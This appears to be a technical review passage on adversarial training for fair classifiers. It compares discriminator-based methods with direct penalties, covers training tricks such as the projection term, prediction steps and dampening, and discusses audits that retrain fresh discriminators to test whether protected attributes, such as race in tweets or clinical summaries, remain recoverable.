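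Dang and colleagues' fairness measure makes this result harder to interpret. It is the area between two groups' ROC curves, which shows whether the model separates right from wrong answers equally well in both groups. A discriminator that receives only the features pushes towards demographic parity, and a model can satisfy parity while still being more accurate for one group. They confirmed that the discriminator's loss was within 0.005 nats of chance at λ = 1, so the method may have achieved parity without reducing the area between the curves.

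### When a discriminator has an advantage

Direct penalties have done better in repeated runs when there are two groups, a single score and a goal of demographic parity. The case for a discriminator is stronger when the protected attribute has many values. Ten groups form 45 pairs, and a gap penalty needs enough members of each group in every batch to estimate that group's average. A continuous attribute such as age must be divided into ranges to form groups. A discriminator can instead output a probability density, as in Louppe and colleagues' experiment with a normally distributed Z.

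*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) gives an extreme case, a crime dataset with ten continuous demographic variables. One existing penalty estimates the average prediction at each point of a grid of attribute values. With 18 values per variable, the grid would have 18¹⁰ (about 3.6 trillion) points. Storing its coordinates for one batch of 200 people would take 28.6 petabytes.

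This argument works against gap penalties and grids but not against HSIC, which can handle continuous or multidimensional attributes because it needs only a measure of similarity between two people's attributes. HSIC does depend on large batches and a suitable kernel width. A discriminator also has limits, since one that predicts only the average value of a continuous attribute will miss scores that reveal whether someone is at either extreme or in the middle.

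Full independence may also be more than the user needs. Petrulionyte and colleagues consider a lender who wants average credit scores to be equal across demographic profiles but does not mind if the spread differs. Adversarial training and HSIC would penalise the difference in spread as well, which can reduce accuracy for no benefit. They instead penalise

Var(E[f(X) | Z])

the variance of the average prediction as the protected attribute changes. To estimate that average, they train a second network h to predict the classifier's output from the attribute, the reverse of what a discriminator does. They report accuracy and fairness at least competitive with those of existing methods, including an adversarial one, although they judge fairness by the quantity their own method optimises.

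Their direct penalty turns out to be a minimax game. By the law of total variance,

Var(E[f(X) | Z]) = Var(f(X)) − min over h of E[(f(X) − h(Z))²]

The last term subtracts the loss of the second network, h, so the predictor's objective again improves when h's loss rises, and h has to be adjusted as the predictor changes at every step. With two groups, h is a pair of averages that can be computed exactly from a batch, but with ten continuous variables it has to be a trained model, so a method without a discriminator still has the problem of training two networks together.

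## Comparative experiments: changes to the training procedure

Benchmarks usually train each method with a single procedure, so their results do not show whether a different procedure would make adversarial training more reliable. Researchers have tested some of the many proposed changes in controlled comparisons, but the only evidence for others is a remark about what worked.

| Change | Problem it targets | Evidence |
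|---|---|---|
| Projection term | Prediction steps that help the discriminator | A comparison on Adult and altered versions of it; one contrary remark |
| Fairness weight that grows during training | Training stuck in poor solutions | A remark |
| Pretraining and extra discriminator steps | A discriminator that gives poor guidance | A remark |
| Prediction step | Oscillation and collapse | Comparisons on Adult, images and GANs |
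| Runge–Kutta steps | Oscillation caused by large steps | Comparisons in domain adaptation |
| Dampening and stacking | One network overpowering the other | A comparison on representations |
| Direct penalty alongside the discriminator | Failure to converge | Tests of the combined method |

### The projection term

Celis and Keswani tested the projection term most directly. This term removes the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the gradient of the discriminator's loss. They trained a logistic regression classifier with and without the term on each of several datasets: the original Adult data and the altered versions mentioned earlier, in which income is more strongly correlated with sex (0.80 in one altered version, compared with 0.21 in the original).

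The parity ratio was higher with the projection term on every dataset. With plain gradient descent and no projection term, the ratio was high for the first few steps and then dropped quickly, so the classifier was never both accurate and fair. With an accelerated form of gradient descent and no projection term, the ratio was never high. The paper shows these results as plots and does not state how many runs they represent.

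The contrary evidence is a single sentence by Roh and colleagues, who say the term made training less stable but give no measurements.

Celis and Keswani also compared their method with others, including an implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method from AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit. This is the implementation that predicted a low income for everyone on the three datasets with the highest correlations. It also uses the projection term, so the term does not prevent a classifier from collapsing to a constant prediction.

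Their own method had an extra safeguard. During training it recorded the most accurate parameters whose parity ratio on the training data was at least 0.9, and returned those at the end. A run that collapsed late could therefore still produce a useful classifier. The safeguard is less of a concern for the comparison of update rules, because the projection term also helped when they switched it off.

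A second experiment aimed for equal false discovery rates, meaning that the same share of positive predictions is wrong in each group. Celis and Keswani report that their method produced more equal rates than the others, with similar accuracy on most datasets. The toolkit's version of Zhang and colleagues' method again failed on some datasets, returning errors or only negative predictions.

### Why the two papers could disagree

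The papers used different fairness weights. In the training curves of Celis and Keswani, λ starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.01 by step 100. Roh and colleagues tried weights of up to 0.85 on clean data and scaled down the prediction loss as the other weights rose. With 0.85 for fairness and 0.1 for robustness, the prediction loss has a weight of 0.05, so the fairness weight is 17 times as large.

In the two-variable model, suppose again that the most accurate classifier has a gap of 20 points, and that training starts with no gap and an untrained discriminator. With Celis and Keswani's step size of 0.1 and their falling λ, the ordinary update produces a gap of almost 20 points after 100 steps, because the fairness term is too weak to oppose the prediction loss. With the projection term, the gap is only about 3 points. The projection term blocks the prediction loss from widening the gap, so even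 a tiny λ is enough to keep the gap small.

With λ = 17, the ordinary update converges to a gap of 1.1 points, so adding the projection term can reduce the gap only slightly. The term also removes damping, which lowers the largest stable step from 0.11 to 0.06 when updates are simultaneous. Both papers' findings could therefore hold in their own settings.

However, the weights are not strictly comparable. The fairness function of Celis and Keswani contains a direct penalty on the gap as well as a discriminator, and the paper does not give the penalty's weight. As written, the penalty also sums over the whole dataset where one would expect an average, which could make it very strong. The discriminator term has the wrong sign, as explained earlier, so any gain in parity would have to come from the penalty. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for combining the projection term with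 a direct penalty than for using the projection term in an adversarial game.

FR-Train's ablation removes parts of the method one at a time. Without its robustness discriminator, FR-Train is close to Zhang and colleagues' method minus the projection term. Roh and colleagues report results on COMPAS for both this version of FR-Train and Zhang and colleagues' method, which allows a rough comparison in a real adversarial game.

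| Method | Accuracy, clean labels | Parity ratio, clean labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Parity ratio, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 68.0% | 0.846 | 57.0% | 0.813 |
| FR-Train without the robustness discriminator | 67.8% | 0.846 | 58.0% | 0.802 |

The differences are no larger than the variation between seeds that the paper reports for the full FR-Train on the corrupted data. So the projection term seems to make little difference to the result once both versions have been tuned to a similar parity ratio. These results don't include the number of tuning attempts, which would be higher for a less stable method. The two versions may also differ in other details, such as pretraining.

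### Growing and shrinking fairness weights

Zhang and colleagues changed λ during training because their first attempts at equalized odds on Adult ran into local minima. The classifiers often ended up closer to demographic parity, possibly because the discriminator learned to use the score before it learned to combine the score with the true label. A discriminator that ignores the label pushes the classifier towards demographic parity.

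They found that the classifier learned to fool the discriminator much more easily when λ grew as √t, where t is the step number. To keep training from diverging, they shrank the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t. They do not report results without the schedule, so its effect is unknown.

Celis and Keswani instead decreased λ, typically as 1/√t, and kept the step size constant. How far the fairness term moves the classifier at each step depends on λ times the step size, which shrinks as 1/√t under both schedules. The schedules differ in how far the prediction loss moves the classifier. If every step starts at size 1, the fairness steps add up to 18.6 over 100 steps under either schedule, but the prediction steps add up to 5.2 under Zhang and colleagues' schedule and 100 under Celis and Keswani's.

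This comparison assumes plain gradient descent, but Zhang and colleagues used Adam. Adam rescales every step, so a growing λ mostly changes the step's direction rather than its length. As training proceeds, the steps shrink and the fairness term increasingly determines their direction.

Celis and Keswani tested different rates of decay by letting λ shrink as t^(−p) for ten values of p from 0.1 to 1, on the original Adult data and on the version with a correlation of 0.80. By step 100, the slowest decay leaves λ at 63% of its initial value and the fastest leaves it at 1%, yet accuracy and parity on the test data hardly changed with the rate. That would be surprising for an ordinary update, whose remaining gap depends on λ, but all of these runs used the projection term. The result is consistent with the projection term being mainly responsible for reducing the gap, though a very strong direct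 penalty could have the same effect.

None of these papers compares a growing weight with a shrinking one on the same model. In theory, a growing weight is better for an ordinary update, because the gap can approach zero only if λ keeps rising.

### Pretraining and update ratios

Roh and colleagues describe their training routine in an appendix. They first train the classifier alone for a few epochs (passes through the training data), keeping the fairness discriminator's parameters frozen until the classifier reaches a certain accuracy. They then update the discriminators three or five times for each update of the classifier. The classifier uses Adam, and the discriminators use ordinary stochastic gradient descent. They report that freezing the discriminator stabilised training, but they don't compare results with and without freezing, or between the two update ratios.

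Freezing could plausibly help with early noise, because an untrained classifier's scores change quickly and whatever the discriminator learns from them is soon outdated. The usual schedule in domain adaptation, which raises λ gradually from 0, has a similar purpose. But the discriminator then starts with an accurate but unfair classifier and has to undo a gap that has already formed.

The two-variable model suggests what extra discriminator steps do. The table uses alternating updates and λ = 17, the highest relative weight in the example above. The last column shows how much the swings shrink with a step size of 0.1.

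| Discriminator steps per classifier step | Largest stable step size | Reduction per classifier step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 27% |

Extra discriminator steps make the swings die out after fewer classifier updates, but they also lower the largest stable step size. A discriminator that has nearly caught up responds to the whole gap at once, so a large classifier step overshoots. The extra steps don't reduce total computation either, since the swings shrink by about 5% per update in every row when the updates of both networks are counted. In practice, though, the discriminator is often the smaller network, so its updates take less computation. FR-Train's fairness discriminator, for example, has only a single layer.

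### The prediction step

Yadav and colleagues tested their prediction step, which trains the discriminator against an extrapolation of the classifier's last update, in several settings. Their fairness experiment on Adult repeats Edwards and Storkey's protocol of selecting the best of 100 random network designs for each trade-off between accuracy and the group gap. They report that with the prediction step, the selected models did better on the test data and tended to have stronger encoders. They show this only in a plot.

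Choosing the best of 100 models is an odd way to test a method for preventing failures, because the best model may be excellent even if half of the runs collapse. The prediction step could have produced the stronger encoders by preventing some runs from collapsing, but the paper doesn't report how many runs collapsed in this experiment.

Another of their experiments is more informative, although its task was to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The researchers added visual noise to 70% of the odd digits and 30% of the even ones, so noise served as a protected attribute. A second network could detect the noise with 100% accuracy from the internal features of an ordinary network trained on this task.

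The discriminator's target accuracy here is 70% rather than 50%. An accurate classifier's output reveals whether a digit is odd, and the discriminator can be right 70% of the time by guessing "noisy" for odd digits and "clean" for even ones.

With a learning rate of 0.0001, the prediction step made almost no difference. With 0.001, training collapsed early without the step but remained stable with it. The same happened with Adam at its default settings. The step therefore seems to widen the range of usable learning rates more than it improves a run that was already working.

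The evidence is strongest for GANs. Yadav and colleagues trained a standard image generator with five learning rates and five seeds each, for 25 runs per method. Ordinary training collapsed in 20 runs, and training with the prediction step collapsed in one. A slower method, which simulates several future discriminator updates before each generator update, collapsed in 14. The prediction step raised the time per epoch from 35 to 38 seconds, compared with 139 seconds for the slower method.

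In domain adaptation, the prediction step raised accuracy on four of six pairs of image collections, by up to 6.9 percentage points, and lowered it on the other two, by up to 3.0 points. Because the step adds so little computation, it would be easy to test in a fairness benchmark with many random seeds.

### Runge–Kutta updates

Acuna and colleagues tested their Runge–Kutta updates on domain adaptation, not fairness, and measured accuracy on the new dataset.

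On a benchmark for adapting from computer-generated images to photographs, accuracy rose from 71.7 ± 0.7% with gradient descent and momentum to 73.8 ± 0.3% with the simplest Runge–Kutta method. With a stronger adaptation method, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.4%, and training reached its best result after 10,500 steps instead of 29,500. Each Runge–Kutta step took less than twice as long as a gradient descent step, so training was still faster overall.

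The first comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because Acuna and colleagues also used a higher learning rate and a different batch size for their own method. The higher learning rate is arguably part of the method's advantage, since Runge–Kutta methods tolerate larger steps according to their theory. They tuned the baseline thoroughly, which makes an unfair comparison less likely.

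They also ran tests on handwritten digits, tuning each optimiser's settings separately. Adam was the least stable of the standard optimisers and diverged at learning rates above 0.001. This is relevant to fairness because Zhang and colleagues used Adam for both networks. Extragradient, a classic method for games, did worse than plain gradient descent and could not train at learning rates above 0.006.

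The extragradient result is hard to reconcile with the two-variable model. Like the simplest Runge–Kutta method, extragradient takes a trial step and computes a second gradient, but it then moves from the starting point using only that second gradient. At λ = 99, its largest stable step in the model is about 0.117, slightly above the 0.105 of the simplest Runge–Kutta method and almost six times the limit for gradient descent. The two methods differ more without damping, when extragradient still spirals inward for small steps but the Runge–Kutta method spirals slowly outward. Something missing from the model, such as noise from small batches or changes in curvature during training, must account for the result on digits. The ranking of these optimisers may not carry over to fair classifiers, since the comparison did not include any.

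### Dampening and stacking

Knobbout tried to stop either network from overpowering the other. The method, dampening, compares the discriminator's accuracy on a batch with the accuracy of always guessing the larger group:

δ = max(0, accuracy − share of larger group) / (1 − share of larger group)

If 60% of a batch belongs to one group and the discriminator classifies 80% of the batch correctly, δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. When δ is near 0, the discriminator has little effect on the encoder and has time to learn. When δ is near 1, the discriminator hardly updates and has its full effect on the encoder.

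Stacking trains encoders one after another. Once the first has learned to hide some of the information, its parameters stay fixed and a new encoder trains on its output. Later encoders cannot recover information that an earlier one has destroyed.

Knobbout tested the combination on representations learned without a label to predict. The encoder had to preserve the data while hiding whether a handwritten digit was an 8, or whether a film review was positive. The table gives the accuracy (mean and standard deviation over ten repeats, in per cent) with which a freshly trained neural network recovered the hidden attribute, so lower values are better.

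| Method | Digits | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 90 | 50 |
| No discriminator in training | 99 | 81 |
| Basic method, logistic discriminator | 95 ± 1 | 65 ± 13 |
| Basic method, neural discriminator | 95 ± 1 | 69 ± 12 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 98 ± 1 | 61 ± 4 |
| Dampening, two encoders | 95 ± 1 | 54 ± 2 |
| Dampening, three encoders | 93 ± 2 | 53 ± 3 |

On the reviews, dampening with a single encoder cut the standard deviation from 12 or 13 points to 4. On the digits, it hid the attribute less well than the basic method did, and only the version with three encoders hid it better. Dampening therefore seems to improve stability, while stacking encoders seems to help hide the attribute. The experiments do not fully separate these effects, because no run used stacking without dampening, and the new method also updates both networks at once, whereas the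 basic method alternates between them.

The basic method did slightly better on the reviews when it used the weaker, logistic discriminator. Knobbout attributes this to the logistic discriminator converging faster, which makes its gradients more informative after each turn.

Dampening would work poorly with a discriminator that receives only the classifier's decision. In the earlier table of 200 people, the best discriminator is right for 59.5%, so δ is 0.19 and the fairness term loses four-fifths of its strength despite a gap of 19 points. With two equal groups, δ equals the gap, so the fairness term weakens as the gap shrinks. In the two-variable model with λ = 99, dampening would leave a gap of 4 points instead of 0.2. In the earlier example where the best guess is always "man", δ is zero and the discriminator has no effect on the classifier. A version based on cross-entropy would avoid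 this last problem.

### Several discriminators and maximum-entropy targets

FR-Train has a fairness discriminator and a robustness discriminator, which protects against corrupted labels. On clean COMPAS data, removing the robustness discriminator changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. Removing the fairness discriminator lowered the parity ratio from 0.838 to 0.482. Roh and colleagues' ablation provides no evidence that the robustness discriminator makes the adversarial training for fairness more stable.

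Knobbout suggests training against a series of increasingly strong discriminators for the same attribute, since a representation that fools a weak discriminator may not fool a strong one, but leaves this for future work. Duplicating a discriminator should not help. In the two-variable model, the average slope of two identical discriminators follows the same equation as the slope of one, so the swings are unchanged. Any benefit would have to come from differences between the discriminators, such as capacity or learning speed.

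Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy target, which rewards the encoder for making the discriminator's predictions uncertain, removes one cause of overshooting, but it suits a high-dimensional representation better than a binary output. In the two-variable model, the entropy of the discriminator's predictions is log 2 − u²/2, where u is the slope of its prediction. This formula does not include the gap between the groups, so the target would give the classifier no gradient to reduce that gap.

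### A discriminator with a direct penalty

Two recent methods keep the discriminator but add a penalty in case adversarial training fails. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, train a network that sets a different price for each customer. A discriminator tries to infer the customer's gender from the internal representation. The training loss also includes

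λ |average price for women − average price for men|

because a retailer whose adversarial training did not converge could break the law on price discrimination.

The experiment used profiles and friendships from a Slovak social network, with simulated data on what each person would pay. On one of the two datasets, with the simplest demand model, three versions of the method earned average profits of 10.9 to 11.9 per customer, compared with 5.9 when everyone was charged the same price. The average price gaps over five runs were 0.16, 0.37 and 0.43, all below the researchers' limit of 0.5.

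Chen and colleagues considered only models with a gap of at most 0.5 on the training and validation customers. This did not guarantee that the gap would stay within that limit on the test network, where new customers replaced the validation ones. The version with an average gap of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.16. Five gaps between 0 and 0.5 with that average could have a standard error of at most about 0.09, so if the reported standard error is correct, at least one run exceeded the limit. A single training run therefore still needs checking, even with a discriminator, a penalty and a selection rule.

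*FairITR* uses a similar combination for its treatment rules, where a treatment can be medical care, a social programme or another intervention. Its discriminator receives the last hidden layer, and its penalty is based on the covariance between the protected attribute and the network's output. Fairness means that each group has the same chance of each treatment. Unfairness is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' treatment shares, so if one group's shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the other's are 40%, 30% and 30%, it is 0.10. The paper reports that the method substantially reduced unfairness on real data and that its treatment outcomes were competitive with those of existing methods. Because this comparison tests the whole method, it does not separate the penalty's contribution from the discriminator's.

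A penalty may also make training more stable. In the two-variable model, adding a penalty of 9w²/2 on the gap w raises the largest stable step at λ = 99 from 0.02 to 0.10 with simultaneous updates. The penalty responds immediately to the gap, so it damps the swings that the slower discriminator causes. A penalty on the absolute gap, like the one in the pricing method, also keeps its full strength as the gap shrinks, so a finite weight can be enough to equalise the averages.

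The discriminator then only has to find differences that the penalty misses, such as prices that vary more in one group than in the other. If the discriminator fails to converge, the penalty still controls the averages but not these other differences.

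## Audits: testing a trained classifier with a new discriminator

Adversarial training often ends with a discriminator that does no better than chance. This happens when the classifier's output is independent of the group, but it can also happen when the groups still differ and the discriminator fails to detect it. The discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference with any parameter setting. Or it may be poorly trained, so that a good setting exists but training has not found it, for example because the classifier changes too quickly.

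An audit can help tell these explanations apart. The auditor freezes the trained network, trains a new discriminator (also called an attacker or a probe) from scratch on the network's outputs, and tests it on people who were not in its training data. Because the outputs no longer change, the auditor can train the new discriminator until it reaches its best result.

| Result of the audit | Likely reason the training discriminator was at chance |
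|---|---|
| A new discriminator of the same design beats chance | It was poorly trained |
| The same design stays at chance, but a stronger one beats it | It was too weak |
| No new discriminator beats chance | The output is independent of the group, or the difference is too subtle for the designs and data used |

### What a weak discriminator can miss

The guarantee of exact fairness requires an optimal discriminator, but Zhang and colleagues also work out what a limited one can establish. If a discriminator that uses linear regression to predict the group does no better with the score than without it, the score has no linear relationship with the group, though other relationships may remain. For example, 100 women and 100 men could have the following scores.

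| Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 |

Both groups have an average score of 0.5, but the men's scores are more spread out. A logistic discriminator's predicted probability of "man" can only increase or only decrease as the score rises. Neither helps, so its best slope is zero, which gives a loss of 0.693 nats and an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing.

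The difference also doesn't show at a threshold of 0.5, because half of each group scores above it, but at 0.7 the positive rates are 10% for women and 40% for men. A discriminator that predicts "man" for scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and "woman" for the others is right 80% of the time, and the best possible loss is 0.500 nats. The logistic discriminator would reach that loss if it also received (score − 0.5)² as an input, which is an easy fix for someone who already knows that this input is missing.

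A linear discriminator can also miss violations of equalized odds. It computes a + b × score + c × label, with the same slope b for both labels. Suppose that high-earning men score 0.1 higher on average than high-earning women, that low-earning men score 0.1 lower than low-earning women, and that all four groups are the same size. The two differences cancel, so the best b is zero. The discriminator would need a separate slope for each label to detect this violation. With a single slope, it rules out a linear relationship only on average over the labels, not within each label as Zhang and colleagues conclude.

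### Recovering demographic attributes from text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) audited networks they had trained on tweets. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally contained positive or negative emojis, and the other whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from an automatic method based on location and wording, so language predicts them unusually well.

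An encoder turned each tweet into a representation, and a discriminator with one hidden layer was trained to predict the attribute from it. The two were trained together using gradient reversal. Every combination of task label and attribute was equally common, so chance was 50%. During training, the discriminator's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there. After 50 passes through the emoji data, it predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new discriminator with the same architecture on the same tweets. The new discriminator predicted race correctly 56.0% of the time.

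The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of predicting the attribute. The first column of numbers is for a network trained on the tweets to predict it, and the other columns are for new discriminators trained on frozen representations.

| Task and attribute | Direct prediction | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 |
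| Mentions, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some information. It eliminated 59% of the new discriminator's advantage over chance in the first row, but only 16% for gender. Each test used about 10,000 tweets, which gives a standard error of roughly half a percentage point, so luck does not explain the remaining advantage.

The new discriminator is itself a classifier built on the representation. With two equal groups, its group gap is twice its advantage over chance, so the gap is 12 points at 56.0% accuracy and 26 points at 63.1%. Someone else could therefore build a classifier with at least that gap. The original emoji classifier may have a smaller gap, because it does not have to use all the information in the representation.

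The training discriminator was strong enough, since a new one with the same architecture succeeded. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the two networks had overfit, removing protected information from the encodings of the training tweets but not from others. They trained new discriminators on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. These discriminators recovered race from the emoji encoder's output with 62.2% accuracy, so adversarial training had not fully removed it even from the encodings of the tweets it used.

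That leaves poor training as the most likely explanation, which fits the earlier two-variable model, where the discriminator lags behind a classifier that keeps changing. Elazar and Goldberg tried two simple ways to help the discriminator catch up: restarting it at intervals, and training it alone for a while before its gradients reached the encoder. Neither solved the problem or improved on their other methods.

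Larger discriminators lowered the recovery rate only in some cases. With 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, the rate for gender fell from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it from 57.3% to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversarial training at all. On the emoji task, no larger discriminator did better than the original. Training with five discriminators lowered the recovery rate there to 54.8%, but no method tested removed the information completely.

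Rare words may be part of the cause. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the emoji experiment with ten random seeds. They compared tweets for which the new discriminators consistently identified the author's race with tweets on which the discriminators were evenly split. The first set contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that such words appear too rarely in training for an encoder to learn to hide what they reveal.

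They also unbalanced the emoji data so that race correlated with the task label. A new discriminator could then predict race well just by working out the emoji label from the representation, which would not show that the representation contains anything more about race. They therefore trained and tested the new discriminator on balanced data. Adversarial training lowered the recovery rate from 73.5% to 60.6%, and this time every larger discriminator made the result worse, with rates between 63.8% and 69.4%.

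### An audit on the Adult dataset

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) argue in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that a discriminator is unnecessary. An imperfect discriminator underestimates the mutual information between the output and the group, so a classifier can lower the estimate without lowering the information. Moyer and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the mutual information instead.

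Let R be a representation computed from the features X alone. Once X is known, R says nothing more about the group Z, and the rules of mutual information then give

I(R;Z) = I(R;X) − H(X|Z) + H(X|R,Z)

The last term is at most the loss of a decoder that reconstructs the features from R and Z. Training therefore compresses the representation, which lowers I(R;X), while keeping the reconstruction accurate. Because the decoder receives the group separately, the representation doesn't have to encode it. H(X|Z) is constant and doesn't affect training, but its value is generally unknown, so the method doesn't certify how much information about the group remains.

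Moyer and colleagues trained new discriminators with zero to three hidden layers on the frozen representations of three methods. The adversarial method came from *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*. The variational fair autoencoder penalises differences between the groups' representations instead of training against a discriminator. These are the results for the Adult dataset, in per cent.

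| Method | Accuracy for income | New discriminator's accuracy for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger class | 75.2 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial method | 83.1 | 88.8 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 84.2 | 77.6 |

The new discriminator easily predicted sex from the adversarial encoder's representation, although the one trained alongside the encoder had predicted it badly. Moyer and colleagues blame weak or poorly trained discriminators, which pass misleading gradients to the encoder. But the new discriminator did almost as well on the autoencoder's representation, so a method can fail this audit without having a discriminator. Their own method halved the new discriminator's advantage over guessing, but 10 points remained.

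The size of the adversarial method's failure is uncertain, because Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much better results that its inventors had reported. Moyer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have accidentally built a stronger discriminator. In an earlier version of their paper, this baseline also had a convergence problem. Like the comparisons of Zhang and colleagues' method on Adult, this comparison may partly measure how well the researchers tuned someone else's method.

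### Audits of language models in 2026

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) applied gradient reversal to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they trained to summarise hospital notes. The protected attribute was the patient's race as recorded by the hospital, in five equally common categories, so chance accuracy was 20%. The discriminator received one vector, the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

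New discriminators recovered race from that vector 20.3% of the time with logistic regression and 20.6% with a small neural network, and both confidence intervals included chance. However, there was little information about race to remove, since the rates were only 23.0% and 21.9% after the same kind of training without the reversed gradient. For the neural network, the confidence intervals with and without the reversed gradient overlap.

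Logistic regression still recovered race about 32% of the time from the average of the internal states over all the tokens in the prompt, even though training had reduced accuracy on the first vector to chance. Liu and colleagues then trained against a neural discriminator on the average itself, and the lowest rate they achieved on validation data was 30.8%. A separate language model could also infer race from the written summaries, with 29.9% accuracy. It did about as well on summaries written by clinicians, so the text probably reflects real medical or social differences between the groups.

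The success on the first vector was also temporary. It appeared at step 1,200 of training with λ = 0.02, but by step 2,000 logistic regression recovered race 22.7% of the time. A larger λ didn't prevent this. With λ = 0.5, the rate at step 2,000 was 22.8%, and the model's score for overlap with the reference summaries was half that of the model trained without the reversed gradient. Liu and colleagues recommend auditing saved versions of the model on validation data and choosing among them, instead of keeping the last one.

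Elazar and Goldberg's warning therefore still applies, in a modified form, to a more recent kind of model. Adversarial training can reduce even a new discriminator's accuracy on a specific vector to chance, but this provides little evidence about the rest of the network. Similarly, in a separate audit for recorded gender, the last-token vector was less predictive after training, but the average over all tokens remained highly predictive. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so these results may not hold for them.

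An audit may find nothing because it has too little data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends working out in advance the smallest effect an audit could detect. Suppose the classifier makes yes-or-no decisions about two groups of equal size, and the new discriminator is the best possible one for those decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the groups at the usual 5% significance level, the test set needs about 780 people. A 5-point gap requires about 3,100, and a 1-point gap about 78,000.

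A stronger discriminator needs more data to train, so it is not always better for an audit. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, kernel-based discriminators had a median AUROC 0.068 below that of linear ones at typical audit sizes, and neural networks were 0.015 below. Liu and colleagues saw something similar. In some cases, their neural network recovered race from the averaged states only 27% of the time. An auditor therefore has to try both linear and nonlinear discriminators, because only a nonlinear one can find a difference like the one in the table of 200 people, but a linear one may do better with little data.

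### Scores are easier to audit than representations

With two groups and a single score, an auditor can compare the groups' positive rates at every threshold instead of training a discriminator. A sample of n people has at most n thresholds that give different decisions, so the auditor can compute the gap at each one and report the largest. The table of 200 people has only three thresholds to check, and the gap is 30 points at two of them. For equalized odds, the auditor can run the same check separately for each true label.

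The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality also bounds the sampling error of this check at all thresholds at once. Zhang and colleagues' test set for Adult has 590 high-earning women and 3,256 high-earning men. With 95% confidence overall, the measured share of each group above any threshold is within 6.1 percentage points of the truth for the women and 2.6 for the men. So even if the measured true positive rates matched at every threshold, the real gap could be as large as 8.7 points at some of them.

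A representation has no such short list of checks, because its numbers can be combined in infinitely many ways, and each combination produces a different score with its own thresholds. Kairouz and colleagues define a successfully censored representation in terms of an optimal discriminator, but an auditor can try only some of the possible discriminators. The best result found so far is therefore a lower bound on what someone could recover.

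Knobbout proposes stating the requirement as a limit, for example that even a very competent discriminator should not exceed 60% accuracy. This is easier to explain to a company's managers than a value of λ. With two equally sized groups, it would also limit the group gap of any classifier built on the representation to 20 percentage points. An audit can prove that a representation violates the limit but can't prove compliance, because a better discriminator might exist.

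The right audit depends on what other people will receive, as does the right input for the discriminator during training. If they receive a representation, Liu and colleagues' results show that the audit must use that exact vector.

### Fooling one discriminator in a GAN

GANs have the same weakness. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) proves that a GAN's discriminator can do no better than chance even when the generator's samples are very far from the real distribution.

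A generator may memorise a list of real images and produce nothing else. If the discriminator has p parameters and the list has about p/ε² images (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors), then with high probability no setting of those parameters can distinguish the list from the full distribution by more than ε. This is because a network with p parameters can represent only a limited number of substantially different tests, and a long enough list gives nearly the right average on all of them at once. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size. A discriminator of unlimited size could recognise every image on the list, and for continuous data the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the list and the full distribution is at its maximum, log 2.

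The representations of two groups could likewise occupy separate sets of points, each spread out like a random sample from the same distribution. A small discriminator would find no difference, but one that stored both sets of points could identify everyone's group.

A discriminator can also have too much capacity. In a finite sample, almost everyone has a unique representation, so a large enough discriminator can memorise each person's group even when the two populations have identical distributions. Arora and colleagues prove that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between samples can be large in this case. An auditor should therefore count only the new discriminator's correct predictions for people who were not in its training data.

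Their theory also includes a positive result for GANs that does not transfer directly to fair classifiers. With enough real images, a limited discriminator's measurements stay accurate throughout training, even though the generator learns from the same images repeatedly. The proof relies on the generator changing only one of the two distributions and always being able to produce fresh samples. A classifier changes both groups' scores and learns from a fixed set of people in each group, so it can fit the peculiarities of both sets.

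### Parity on new data

A classifier can satisfy parity on its training data and violate it on new people. This risk is greatest for small groups. If the training data include 50 women and the classifier makes positive predictions for 40% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 7 points, even for a classifier chosen in advance. A classifier trained to equalise the rates for those 50 women may do worse on others.

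A generalisation bound shows what the risk depends on. Measure the distance d between two groups by taking pairs of classifiers from a given family and finding the largest difference between the groups in how often a pair disagrees. For two groups of equal size and n people in total, the bound says that, with high probability,

d(populations) ≤ d(training samples) + ½(R₀ + R₁) + 2√(log(1/δ)/n)

where δ is the chance of error allowed for each group's sample. The proof is an application of the triangle inequality: the populations can be no further apart than the samples are, plus the distance of each sample from its own population.

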